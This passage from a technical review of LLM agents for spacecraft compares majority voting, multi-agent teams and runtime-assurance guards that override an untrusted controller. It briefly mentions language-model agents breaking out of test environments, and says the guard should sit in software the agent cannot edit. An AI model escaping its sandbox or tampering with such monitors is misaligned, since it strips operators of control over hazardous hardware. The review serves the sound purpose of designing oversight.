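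Three copies of one language model with the same prompt resemble the two Ariane units, except that the random choice of tokens can make the copies answer differently. Voting among them removes mistakes caused by this randomness, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

### Programs by different people

Separately written programs should avoid Ariane's problem if different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification without discussing the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared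 the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 cases out of a million. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers separately made some of the same mistakes. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, as well as when the angle at an end point is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result after rounding. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at JPL, shared several faults with others.

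Voting would still have greatly reduced failures. The published counts imply that two or more programs in a randomly chosen trio fail together in about 37 cases per million, one nineteenth of the failure rate for a single program. If failures were independent, the rate would be about one per million. A later study by Hatton, cited in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), also found that using several versions can bring useful gains even when their failures are not independent.

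Knight and Leveson similarly concluded only that the method may work but can be less reliable than the independence formula predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misstated what the two researchers did.

### Why hard tasks matter

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs written independently need not fail independently. They let θ(x) stand for the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. For two programs picked at random,

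probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The independence formula contains only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

The same reasoning applies to language models. In every row of the table below, the average model fails on 5% of tasks, but the share of tasks on which failures occur differs from row to row.

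| Where the failures fall | Failure rate of a vote among three | Failure rate with very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| On every task, 5% of models fail | 0.7% | 0% |
| On a quarter of tasks, 20% fail | 2.6% | 0% |
| On a tenth of tasks, half fail | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| On one task in 16, 80% fail | 5.6% | 6.3% |

If no task makes more than half of the models fail, voting does not raise the average failure rate. On tasks that most models fail, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how hard real inputs were, so they used invented cases. In one, the average program failed on two in 10,000 inputs, and the hardest inputs made only 10% of programs fail. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in this case it would take 17.

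This model also applies when an operator asks one language model the same question repeatedly, with θ(x) as the chance that a single answer to task x is wrong. No number of votes would produce a correct result on the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Different models might still make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined several hundred models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

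| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. If all three answers differ, there is no majority and the voter can request help. On the Helm figures, an average pair would form a false majority in six out of ten cases where both models are wrong.

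Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, so buying from different suppliers helps somewhat. But they also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. An operator who chooses the most accurate models from several suppliers may therefore get less variety in their errors than expected.

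Two studies from 2026 measured the effect more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the voting method provided no way to identify which one. The comparison slightly favours the single model because the researchers identified it after seeing the scores. The six-point gap is still too large to dismiss, and an operator who tests models before choosing one has the same advantage.

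*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the human figures also include that effect, so it cannot explain the whole difference.

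### Three models reading hazard records

The most careful study of triple modular redundancy with language models is *More Agents, More Reliable?* by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (6 November 2026). It tests models on chemical hazard data, not control. A model receives pictures of a European Chemicals Agency web page and must list the hazard codes shown for a substance. An answer counts as correct only if the whole set of codes matches the official record.

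Tunctürk and colleagues submitted a saved page for each of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, ten times to each of three models. Three of the 270 calls, all to Gemini, failed because of server errors. The voter kept each code that appeared in a majority of the valid answers.

| System | Failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
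| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of real requests would concern substances with two or more hazard codes. All the failures involved such substances. Each range shows how much the estimate varies with the statistician's starting assumptions, so it is not a confidence interval.

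The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It was a large improvement over Qwen and a clear one over Gemini, but no improvement over GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. Tunctürk and colleagues argue that the best model is the right comparison, because a team that didn't use voting would still have to choose one model.

The only failure with voting occurred in a run on acetone, when Gemini's server returned an error. With two answers left, the voter kept a code only if both contained it. Qwen had left out a correct code, so the voter dropped it. With a third answer, the correct models could have outvoted Qwen. The rule for missing answers caused this failure, and the team's mathematical model of the system did not include that rule.

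Nine substances are too few to support firm conclusions. Qwen failed all ten runs on three substances and none on the others, and all of Gemini's failures came from one substance. The 267 calls are therefore closer to nine independent cases than to 267. Even if the substances were a random sample, nine cases without a failure would show only that GPT-5-mini's failure rate was below about 28%. The ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini already overlap in the table, and when the team counted substances instead of calls, the upper ends rose to about 40% for the vote and 34% for GPT-5-mini.

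The data are also weak evidence on whether the models make the same mistakes. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, whereas independent failures would have coincided about three times. But Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so chance alone would put their failures on different substances 57% of the time.

Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that a voter that failed on 5% of requests would put the whole system's failure rate between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini alone. A shared cause of failure had much less effect, raising the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2% at its strongest setting. This is partly because the formula caps the shared cause at the failure rate of the best model. That model, GPT-5-mini, had a rate close to zero, so the formula almost entirely excluded any weakness that only Gemini and Qwen had in common.

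### A million moves without an error

The strongest case for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model that made one mistake per 1,000 moves would almost certainly go wrong within the first 10,000.

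MAKER asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and nothing else. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is correct with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the correct answer gets ahead by k votes first with probability

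1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about one vote in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is about 0.1%, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that errors on the same move are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues tried to make this roughly true. MAKER discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding answers of both kinds, instead of repairing them, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A few moves still had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

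Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- Each step was tiny, and the model was right on it far more often than not.
- Each step had a single correct answer, so the voter could compare answers exactly.
- People had supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- The position of the disks was fully known and did not change while the system waited.

The most important choice in voting is how much of the task each vote covers. An agent that is right 99% of the time on each decision still usually makes at least one mistake in a 100-step plan. Two long plans also almost never match word for word, so votes on whole plans are hard to count. Voting on each decision catches a mistake before the next step builds on it.

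Some spacecraft work resembles the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Expanding an approved plan into detailed commands takes many small steps, each of which usually has a right answer, although ordinary software already handles both this work and the puzzle well. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is different because nobody has supplied the strategy and the most popular answer may be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to form one. They report promising early results with agents that break up multiplication problems by themselves, and leave wider use to future work.

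### Voting on thrust and torque

A thrust command can take any value in a range, and several very different values may be safe, whereas a hazard code is either on the page or not and a Hanoi move is either right or wrong. Suppose a satellite has to turn 180 degrees, and one model proposes turning clockwise and another anticlockwise. Either would work, but averaging the two torques gives zero, so the satellite would not turn.

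A majority vote can fail in the same way if it treats each axis separately. Suppose a spacecraft must dodge debris. One model commands thrust to the left, another upward and the third forward, and any of these commands would avoid the collision. On every axis, however, two of the three models command no thrust. The voter therefore commands no thrust, which no model proposed, and the debris hits the spacecraft.

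Voting on numbers is more reliable when only one narrow range of values is correct. If two of three torque commands are nearly correct, the middle value is either one of them or lies between them, however wrong the third is. But the software still needs a tolerance for deciding whether two values agree. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers, because in an earlier experiment harmless rounding differences had looked like failures.

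Some designs use disagreement only as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, according to Knight and Leveson, two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold for a set time, the system disconnected. This was safe because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. A lander in mid-descent has no such option unless its designers provide a different kind of fallback.

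In practice, a language-model agent should vote on complete manoeuvres, such as "turn clockwise to the target", and leave the torques to a classical controller. It should also keep to the chosen manoeuvre. If it votes again every few seconds, the majority may switch back and forth between left and right, and the craft will then go straight on.

Comparing whole manoeuvres is harder than comparing numbers, because two plans worded differently may mean the same thing. Another language model could judge whether they match, but it would then be part of the voter and add its own errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking another's answers tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. A verifier that rejects physically impossible plans before the votes are counted is safer, because it does not depend on what the models have in common.

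### Power, memory and delay on board

Generating three answers takes roughly three times the computing energy of generating one, and a satellite has little power to spare. Using three different models also takes three times the memory. Three compressed models with 27 billion parameters each would need about 40 gigabytes, more than the best-equipped small satellites have. Asking one model three times avoids the extra memory, but all three answers are then subject to the same weaknesses in that model. Smaller models would fit, but Qwen's results with hazard codes show that a weak third model may add little.

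If the processor can run only one model at a time, the delay triples as well. The slow attitude loop described earlier stays stable only if replies take less than about seven seconds. A model that replies in three seconds meets that limit, but three such replies in a row take nine seconds. On the space station, ASTREA's language model took at least 40 seconds per reply. At that speed, the three million or more answers that MAKER needed would take about four years.

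Running the models in parallel shortens the wait, but the voter then needs a limit on how long it waits for a slow one. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, independently of the others. All three arrive in time in only 86% of cases, while at least two arrive in time in 99.3%. A voter that can act on two replies will therefore rarely have too few, but if each model is wrong 5% of the time, both answers are right in only about 90% of cases, compared with 99.3% for a correct majority among three. A single late reply can undo the benefit of voting, as the lost Gemini call did for acetone. Engineers have to decide before launch what the spacecraft should do when only two answers arrive and they differ.

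## Dividing the work among several agents

Agents can also split a job between them, rather than all answering the same question as in voting. A planner proposes what to do, an executor turns the plan into commands, a checker looks for mistakes, and a coordinator assigns the work and combines the results. Each agent then has a smaller job and needs fewer permissions, but it also relies on what the others report, so it can build on another agent's mistake.

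### How a wrong diagnosis spreads

Suppose a small satellite has four reaction wheels, one of them a spare, and the speed sensor on wheel 2 develops a fault. The sensor's reading suddenly drops by a tenth of the wheel's top speed, although the wheel is spinning normally. A diagnosis agent reads the telemetry and reports a failed bearing in wheel 2. The report is correctly formatted and names a real part and a plausible fault. The planner writes a sound procedure for switching from wheel 2 to the spare, and the executor turns it into valid commands.

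A checker that reads only the diagnosis and the plan will find nothing wrong, because the commands exist, the plan stays within the power budget, and the spare wheel works. The satellite loses the use of a healthy wheel, and the next real wheel failure will leave it with two.

The checker could catch the mistake if it had the gyroscope readings and the diagnosis agent had not used them. A wheel that slows down passes its spin to the satellite. On a satellite with InnoCube's wheels and moment of inertia, a wheel that lost a tenth of its top speed would set the satellite turning at about 4 degrees per second. If the gyroscope shows no such turn, the wheel did not slow down. A checker could also use a different method, such as simulating a failed bearing and comparing the result with the telemetry.

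The risk depends on how the checker handles wrong diagnoses in particular:

chance of acting on a wrong diagnosis = chance that the diagnosis is wrong × chance that the checker accepts a wrong diagnosis

Suppose one diagnosis in ten is wrong, roughly the rate for SpaceHMchat, the power-system copilot. If a checker with the same evidence as the diagnosing agent accepts 80% of the wrong diagnoses, the satellite acts on a wrong diagnosis in 8% of cases. If a checker with gyroscope data accepts 10% of them, that falls to 1%. A checker that approved everything would still be right 90% of the time, so testers have to measure a checker on diagnoses known to be wrong.

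*MonoScale* (2026) describes such a case, in which a team of ten agents worked on a question about a scientific paper. The coordinator gave the check to the same text-search agent that had looked for the answer, and the team failed. In another run, the coordinator sent the question to an agent that could read images, which found the answer in a microscope picture. The case illustrates the paper's own method, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

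*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar failures in agents tested on forecasting. In one case, the later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. In another, the agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. Hitomi's fault protection, which used no language model, had a similar flaw because it calculated the Sun's direction from the attitude estimate it was meant to check.

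### A catalogue of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems. They read 150 records closely and identified 14 types of failure, which fall into three categories. The experts who labelled the failures agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

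| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its instructions or repeats a finished step |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or does not ask about an unclear request |
| Task verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early, or a checker approves a wrong result |

These are shares of the failures found, so they do not give the chance that a team will fail. None of the tasks involved a spacecraft. The share for verification probably understates the value of a good checker, because one could also have stopped some failures that began elsewhere.

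Several of the systems already had a checker, but it checked only superficial things, such as whether a program compiled. Two redesigns by Cemri and colleagues raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6%. Some failures therefore result from how people organise the agents, and a better language model alone may not prevent them.

### One agent or a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks covered finance, web research, office work, programming, computer administration and planning in the game Minecraft.

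| Design | How it works | Average success | Average turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and their answers are simply joined together | 37.0% | 11 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 28 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 26 | 7.8 |
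| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 44 | 5.1 |

The value of 17.2 in the last column estimates how much extra computation the independent agents' errors caused, based on records of their work. It does not mean that they failed 17 times as many tasks. The success rates imply that independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and that centralized teams failed about as often as a single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once the statistical model included other features of the teams. The independent teams were a weak comparison too, because they had no step for comparing answers or voting.

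The type of task made a much larger difference. In finance, a centralized team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. In Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, and every team did worse. The centralized team succeeded 28% of the time. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. The team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

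Spacecraft work includes both types of task. Several agents could search the power, thermal and attitude records at the same time for signs of a fault. Recovery from the fault is more like crafting, because each command depends on the state the last one left, and a single agent may do it better.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is approximate. On office work, a single agent scored 63%, yet a debating team scored 66%, and the statistical support weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. But any agent fit to command a spacecraft would have to score far above 45%, so a team is unlikely to raise the average score much. A team might still be worthwhile if it made the remaining failures less harmful, but the study did not measure this.

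### PHOENIX

PHOENIX, the design Islam and Moraliyage proposed for CubeSats, divides fault recovery between a small language model on the satellite and six agents on the ground. A CubeSat is out of radio contact for about 85 minutes of each 96-minute orbit, and during that time the onboard model repairs what it can. At the next contact, it sends a short health report listing the faults it has repaired, the failures it predicts and the problems it needs help with.

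On the ground, a supervisor agent assigns the work. A triage agent ranks the faults by severity, a memory agent looks up similar cases, a diagnosis agent identifies the cause, and a command agent writes the commands. A safety agent must then validate the commands, and the supervisor must approve them, before they are sent. All six agents would be copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, each trained on data for its role.

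The two approvals may give less protection than they appear to, because all the agents work from the same health report. The safety agent is trained on tables of operating limits, so it may reject a forbidden command. But it would have no gyroscope readings to check a diagnosis of a failed bearing.

The radio link could carry more evidence. Islam and Moraliyage calculate that sending every reading from one orbit would take 18.6 minutes, while sending the selected data takes 20 seconds. Even a five-minute contact could therefore carry the selected data and about a quarter of the raw readings, but it would then carry less scientific data.

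Repairs on the satellite are made without approval, and the software stores and reuses them unchecked. The weakest model in the design therefore has the most freedom when nobody can intervene.

The published results cover very little of this design. Islam and Moraliyage simulated the store of past repairs using 118 faults recorded over 14 years of one ESA mission. After the first 30 days, about 62% of faults resembled an earlier one closely enough for the software to reuse the earlier repair. The simulation did not test whether the earlier repairs would have worked.

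Reusing repairs would also save very little energy. The paper's estimate is 439 joules over all 118 faults, less than the model uses in two and a half minutes. The rest of PHOENIX is a proposal. Nobody has yet trained the onboard model or tested the six agents together, and the fault-detection score of 88.8% is a target taken from another system.

### SatMend

The evidence for SatMend is much stronger. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used agents on the ground to repair faulty software in simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites. The programs were real components of F Prime, NASA's open-source flight software, running on an ordinary computer, while the orbits and radio links were simulated. The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol.

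Each satellite had two programs, one of them faulty. Some of the faulty programs had errors in their code, while others needed only a restart or a corrected setting. The agents had 600 seconds to restore the faulty programs, and in four of the six tests they had ground contact for only the first 90 seconds. All repairs reached the group through one gateway satellite, whose own forwarding program was faulty in half the tests.

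SatMend divides the work by component instead of by role. Two agents work in parallel, and each handles every version of the components assigned to it, so what it learns from one version helps with the next. An ordinary program does the checking and delivery:

1. It builds the repaired program and tests both the repaired function and normal operation.
2. It ties the approval to that exact code, so any later edit needs new tests.
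3. It checks that the repair matches the software version on each target satellite.
4. After installation, software on each satellite tests the program again.

These tests show what the program does when it runs, which is evidence the agent did not have when it wrote the repair. A second language model reading the same code could easily miss the same error.

SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty programs, compared with 124 for the best of four other agent-based methods. The tests detected no run that broke a previously working function. However, the 224 programs were copies of a few components and contained only five distinct repair problems. Each method also had only one run per test. The results therefore show that SatMend can deliver a repair to many satellites quickly, but not that it can repair a wide range of faults.

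A fixed table of recovery rules, with no language model, restored 36 programs. In the three tests where the gateway worked, it restored every program that needed only a restart or a corrected setting. It restored none in the tests with a faulty gateway. An operator could therefore leave simple faults to the table and use agents for code errors and a blocked gateway.

SatMend restored everything in five tests and half of the programs in the sixth, which had 64 satellites and a faulty gateway. Luo and colleagues then replayed the same repairs with 270 seconds of initial contact instead of 90. The average recovery rate rose from 91.7% to 95.8%, so short contact explains part of the shortfall.

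They also tried dividing the work more finely, using a new session for each software version. In a test with 32 satellites, eight separate sessions restored 15 programs in the time available, while SatMend's two sessions restored all 32. In a smaller test, both arrangements restored everything, but the separate sessions took 145 seconds, compared with 82 for SatMend's two. Each new session had to work out again how the component functioned. These are only two tests, but they agree with the Minecraft result that splitting connected work wastes effort.

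The repaired programs managed parameters, files and data transfers, so a bad repair would probably interrupt a service without making the satellite tumble. Attitude-control software would need much more demanding tests, including a simulation of the satellite's motion. The same repair goes to many satellites, so an error that the tests missed would become a common-cause failure. Wang recommends releasing updates in stages, with a way to return to the previous version.

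### Gains and costs

Dividing the work lets an operator give each agent narrow permissions. SatMend's agents can edit only the versions assigned to them and have no general command line, which limits the damage if one acts outside its task. Narrow permissions give less protection against bad information, because an agent that can only write diagnoses still influences the agent that writes commands.

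Separate agents can also leave separate records, which help investigators find where an error began. SatMend records the test, the delivery and the final check of each repair separately. SatMend also allows some local recovery, because once the gateway satellite has the complete repair and its commands, the other satellites can install and test the repair without ground contact.

The main drawback of using several agents is delay. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, a single agent averaged 7 turns and a centralized team 28. At about 17 seconds per turn on the Jetson computer described earlier, one agent would take about 2 minutes and the team about 8, most of a ten-minute contact, if the turns ran one after another. Teams also become less efficient beyond a certain size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in its web-development tasks, token use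 per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that.

Messages between agents add their own errors. *MASLab* (2025) found that badly formatted replies caused more than half of the errors on two of three benchmarks in one multi-agent system running on a 14-billion-parameter model. An agent can also misread a well-formed message. Kim and colleagues found misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents also wrote to each other directly. These results favour spacecraft designs with few message routes between agents.

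Responsibility is harder to divide among agents than work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together, so testing each one alone is not enough. After a failure, the records may not reveal a single cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes often interact, and *DCFA* (2026) describes a critical gap in research on why and how such teams fail.

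Several people handled Hitomi's faulty thruster table, and none of them checked it. A team of agents could make the same mistake if each agent relied on the next to catch errors. SatMend reduces this risk by making one program responsible for the final check, which does not deliver a code repair without a matching test record.

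## Guarding a language model with a simpler controller

Unlike voting among models or checking by other agents, runtime assurance does not rely on language models being right most of the time. The agent may send any command, but a monitor checks each one before it reaches the hardware. If a command would bring the spacecraft too close to a safety limit, a simpler, verified fallback controller takes over. The monitor and the fallback together form a guard. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a design for supervising learned agents, traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha.

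### One command through the guard

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, built a guard for a craft that had to keep its line of sight within a set angle of a fixed direction. They tested it on a laboratory platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller and sent some unsafe commands. The guard handles each command as follows:

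1. It receives the requested command and the craft's current attitude and rotation rate.
2. It predicts every state the craft could reach shortly afterwards, allowing for the largest disturbance in the design.
3. It predicts what would happen if the fallback controller took over from any of those states. The craft must stay within the angle limit and end up in the safe set, a region of states in which the designers have proved that the fallback can hold the craft indefinitely.
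4. If the prediction passes, the requested command goes to the motors for one time step. If not, the fallback's command replaces it.
5. At the next time step the guard repeats the test, and the untrusted controller regains authority as soon as one of its commands passes.

The platform updated its commands about ten times a second, and the test took about a millisecond. The guard lets a command through only after confirming that the fallback can still rescue the craft afterwards, so the craft stays safe even if the next command is dangerous or never arrives, as long as disturbances stay within the assumed range.

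This proof does not depend on what the untrusted controller does. An operator who installs a new language model must retest its performance, but the proof about the guard still holds. Suppose an agent sends a dangerous command in one task out of 100, and the guard misses one dangerous command in 1,000. A dangerous command then gets through in one task out of 100,000. Showing the same failure rate by testing the agent alone would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous command. Testing the guard would take only 3,000 dangerous commands, which testers can write themselves. The calculation is valid only if these test commands resemble the ones the agent would send.

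The agent must also be unable to change the guard. Language-model agents have broken out of test environments, so the safety limits should be in software that the agent has no permission to edit.

### Switching to a fallback or altering the command

Abate and colleagues' guard switches between two controllers. Other guards alter the requested command as little as possible. They usually rely on a control barrier function, a quantity h that measures the remaining margin and reaches zero at the safety limit. The guard requires

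rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose a craft has a speed limit of 1 m/s, so h is 1 minus its speed, and α is 0.1 per second. The craft may then accelerate at no more than 0.1 × h. If the agent requests 0.05 m/s², the guard allows all of it at a speed of 0.5 m/s, reduces it to 0.01 m/s² at 0.9 m/s, and allows none at 1 m/s. The guard leaves sideways thrust unchanged if that thrust doesn't affect the limit. A switching guard would allow the full 0.05 m/s² until the craft was about to break the limit, then hand over to the fallback.

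Altering a command usually disturbs the task less, but engineers have to express each limit in a suitable mathematical form. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force project that enforced 14 limits on a satellite's motion, power, temperature and distance from other objects. The project team used barrier functions where they could and switching for the other limits, such as those on fuel use.

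Switching also has advantages. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a paper on robots, proposes a guard that leaves the main controller's commands unchanged until shortly before the last moment when it can certify a recovery, then switches to a recovery controller. The robot loses no performance before the switch, and engineers need an accurate model only of the recovery controller.

With either method, a language-model agent should be told what the guard did. Otherwise it may conclude that a thruster has failed when the guard has only reduced the agent's command. Hobbs and colleagues' interface shows the human operator both the requested action and the one the satellite carried out, and an agent would need the same information.

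When a language model has a supervisory role, its guard can be built into the planning. In *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models* (2026), a model turns the operator's intent into a sequence of behaviours but never chooses a thrust. A second stage converts the behaviours into waypoints, and a conventional optimizer computes a trajectory that respects the safety constraints. *GURU* similarly places a rules engine between its learned agents and verified solvers.

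### A braking example

Suppose a craft is approaching a target 100 metres away and can slow down by 0.05 m/s². If it moves at speed v and its controller takes τ seconds to react, it coasts for v × τ metres before braking and then needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop, where a is the braking deceleration. It can stop in time if

v²/(2a) + v × τ ≤ d

where d is the distance to the target. The formula assumes that the craft coasts while it waits for a new command. If its last command was to thrust towards the target at 0.05 m/s², and that command stays in force, the condition becomes

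v²/(2a) + 2 × v × τ + a × τ² ≤ d

The table gives the highest safe speed in both cases for the reaction times of a guard that runs ten times a second, a fine-tuned LLaMA model from the pursuit game, and ASTREA at its slowest on the space station.

| Reaction time | Safe speed if the craft coasts | Safe speed if it keeps thrusting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.2 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| 3.3 seconds | 3.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
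| 8 minutes | 0.2 m/s | None |

At this distance, a 3.3-second delay reduces the safe speed only slightly, but an 8-minute delay reduces it by more than 90%. If the thruster might stay on for those 8 minutes, even a craft starting at rest would need 11.5 kilometres to stop. With a guard, the craft can safely fly at 3.2 m/s however slow the model is, because the guard does the braking.

The guard restores the speed but does not shorten the model's decision time. Braking from 3.2 m/s takes about a minute, so a craft whose model takes 8 minutes to decide would stop and then wait about seven minutes for its next instruction. This wait is acceptable for an inspection but not for a pursuit.

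### Tests with learned spacecraft controllers

Close approaches are a natural use for such guards. Hobbs and colleagues recall that in 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft collided with a satellite it was trying to meet without human help, after a series of faults. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to fly a 12-kilogram craft around another spacecraft and inspect 99 points on its surface. They then tested four of the networks on drones that imitated spacecraft motion, with a guard that altered unsafe commands.

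Their rule against collisions has the same form as the braking formula with no delay. Their craft can decelerate at 0.078 m/s², so at a gap of 100 metres the rule allows an approach at 3.9 m/s. A separate rule limits speed according to distance and allows only 0.43 m/s there. At that speed the craft could coast for nearly four minutes and still stop in time, which leaves a large margin for a late command or a measurement error.

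Dunlap and colleagues report that the networks and the guard coped well with real disturbances. However, a motion-capture system measured the drones' positions. A spacecraft has to estimate its position with its own sensors, so the test provides little evidence of how the guard would cope with bad measurements. A second guard kept the drones from hitting the walls or each other, because the team did not want to risk unverified software damaging the equipment.

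A guard is useful only if it can keep up with the control loop. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports how long networks and guards took to run on three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant processor, with 1,000 test states for each configuration. The fastest type of guard, together with the network, produced a safe command in under 20 milliseconds. Most of the other guards took well under a second. The slower types predict the fallback's path in flight or solve a harder optimization problem.

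*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) tested a guard that restricted which operating mode a simulated Earth-observation satellite could enter. Without the guard, the satellite failed before completing ten orbits in all 1,000 runs, usually because it ran out of power. With the guard, it completed ten orbits in all 1,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in this simulation is below about 0.3%. The unguarded controller was so poor that the test can't show how much the guard would add to a good one. A satellite can also survive ten orbits without doing much useful work.

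Learned controllers can also come to rely on the guard. Hobbs and colleagues found that when a guard was active during training, networks relied on it to handle risky situations unless the reward penalized each intervention. The guard then has to intervene more often, and any flaw in it matters more. Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) instead applied the safety rules at every stage. A conventional controller that obeyed the rules supplied the training examples, and the training score penalized violations.

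Engineers may be able to prove that a small network is itself safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe work with Stanford researchers that proved a network for docking in two dimensions would always dock from anywhere within a bounded region and would never arrive faster than a safe speed. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, so guards matter more there.

All of these tests took place on the ground, and the guardrails on the Air Force's July 2026 flight ran only in shadow mode.

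### The recovery deadline

A guard can also intervene too early. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) simulated a spacecraft with a language model that turns instructions into formal plans, a learned controller that adapts to faults, and a guard that enforces nine safety rules. A program called a model checker verified that the guard's predictions were sound.

The learned controller recovered 97.8% of the time when an actuator pushed in the opposite direction to its command. It recovered from 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength, compared with 55% for the best conventional adaptive controller. A plain PD controller that didn't allow for faults recovered from none.

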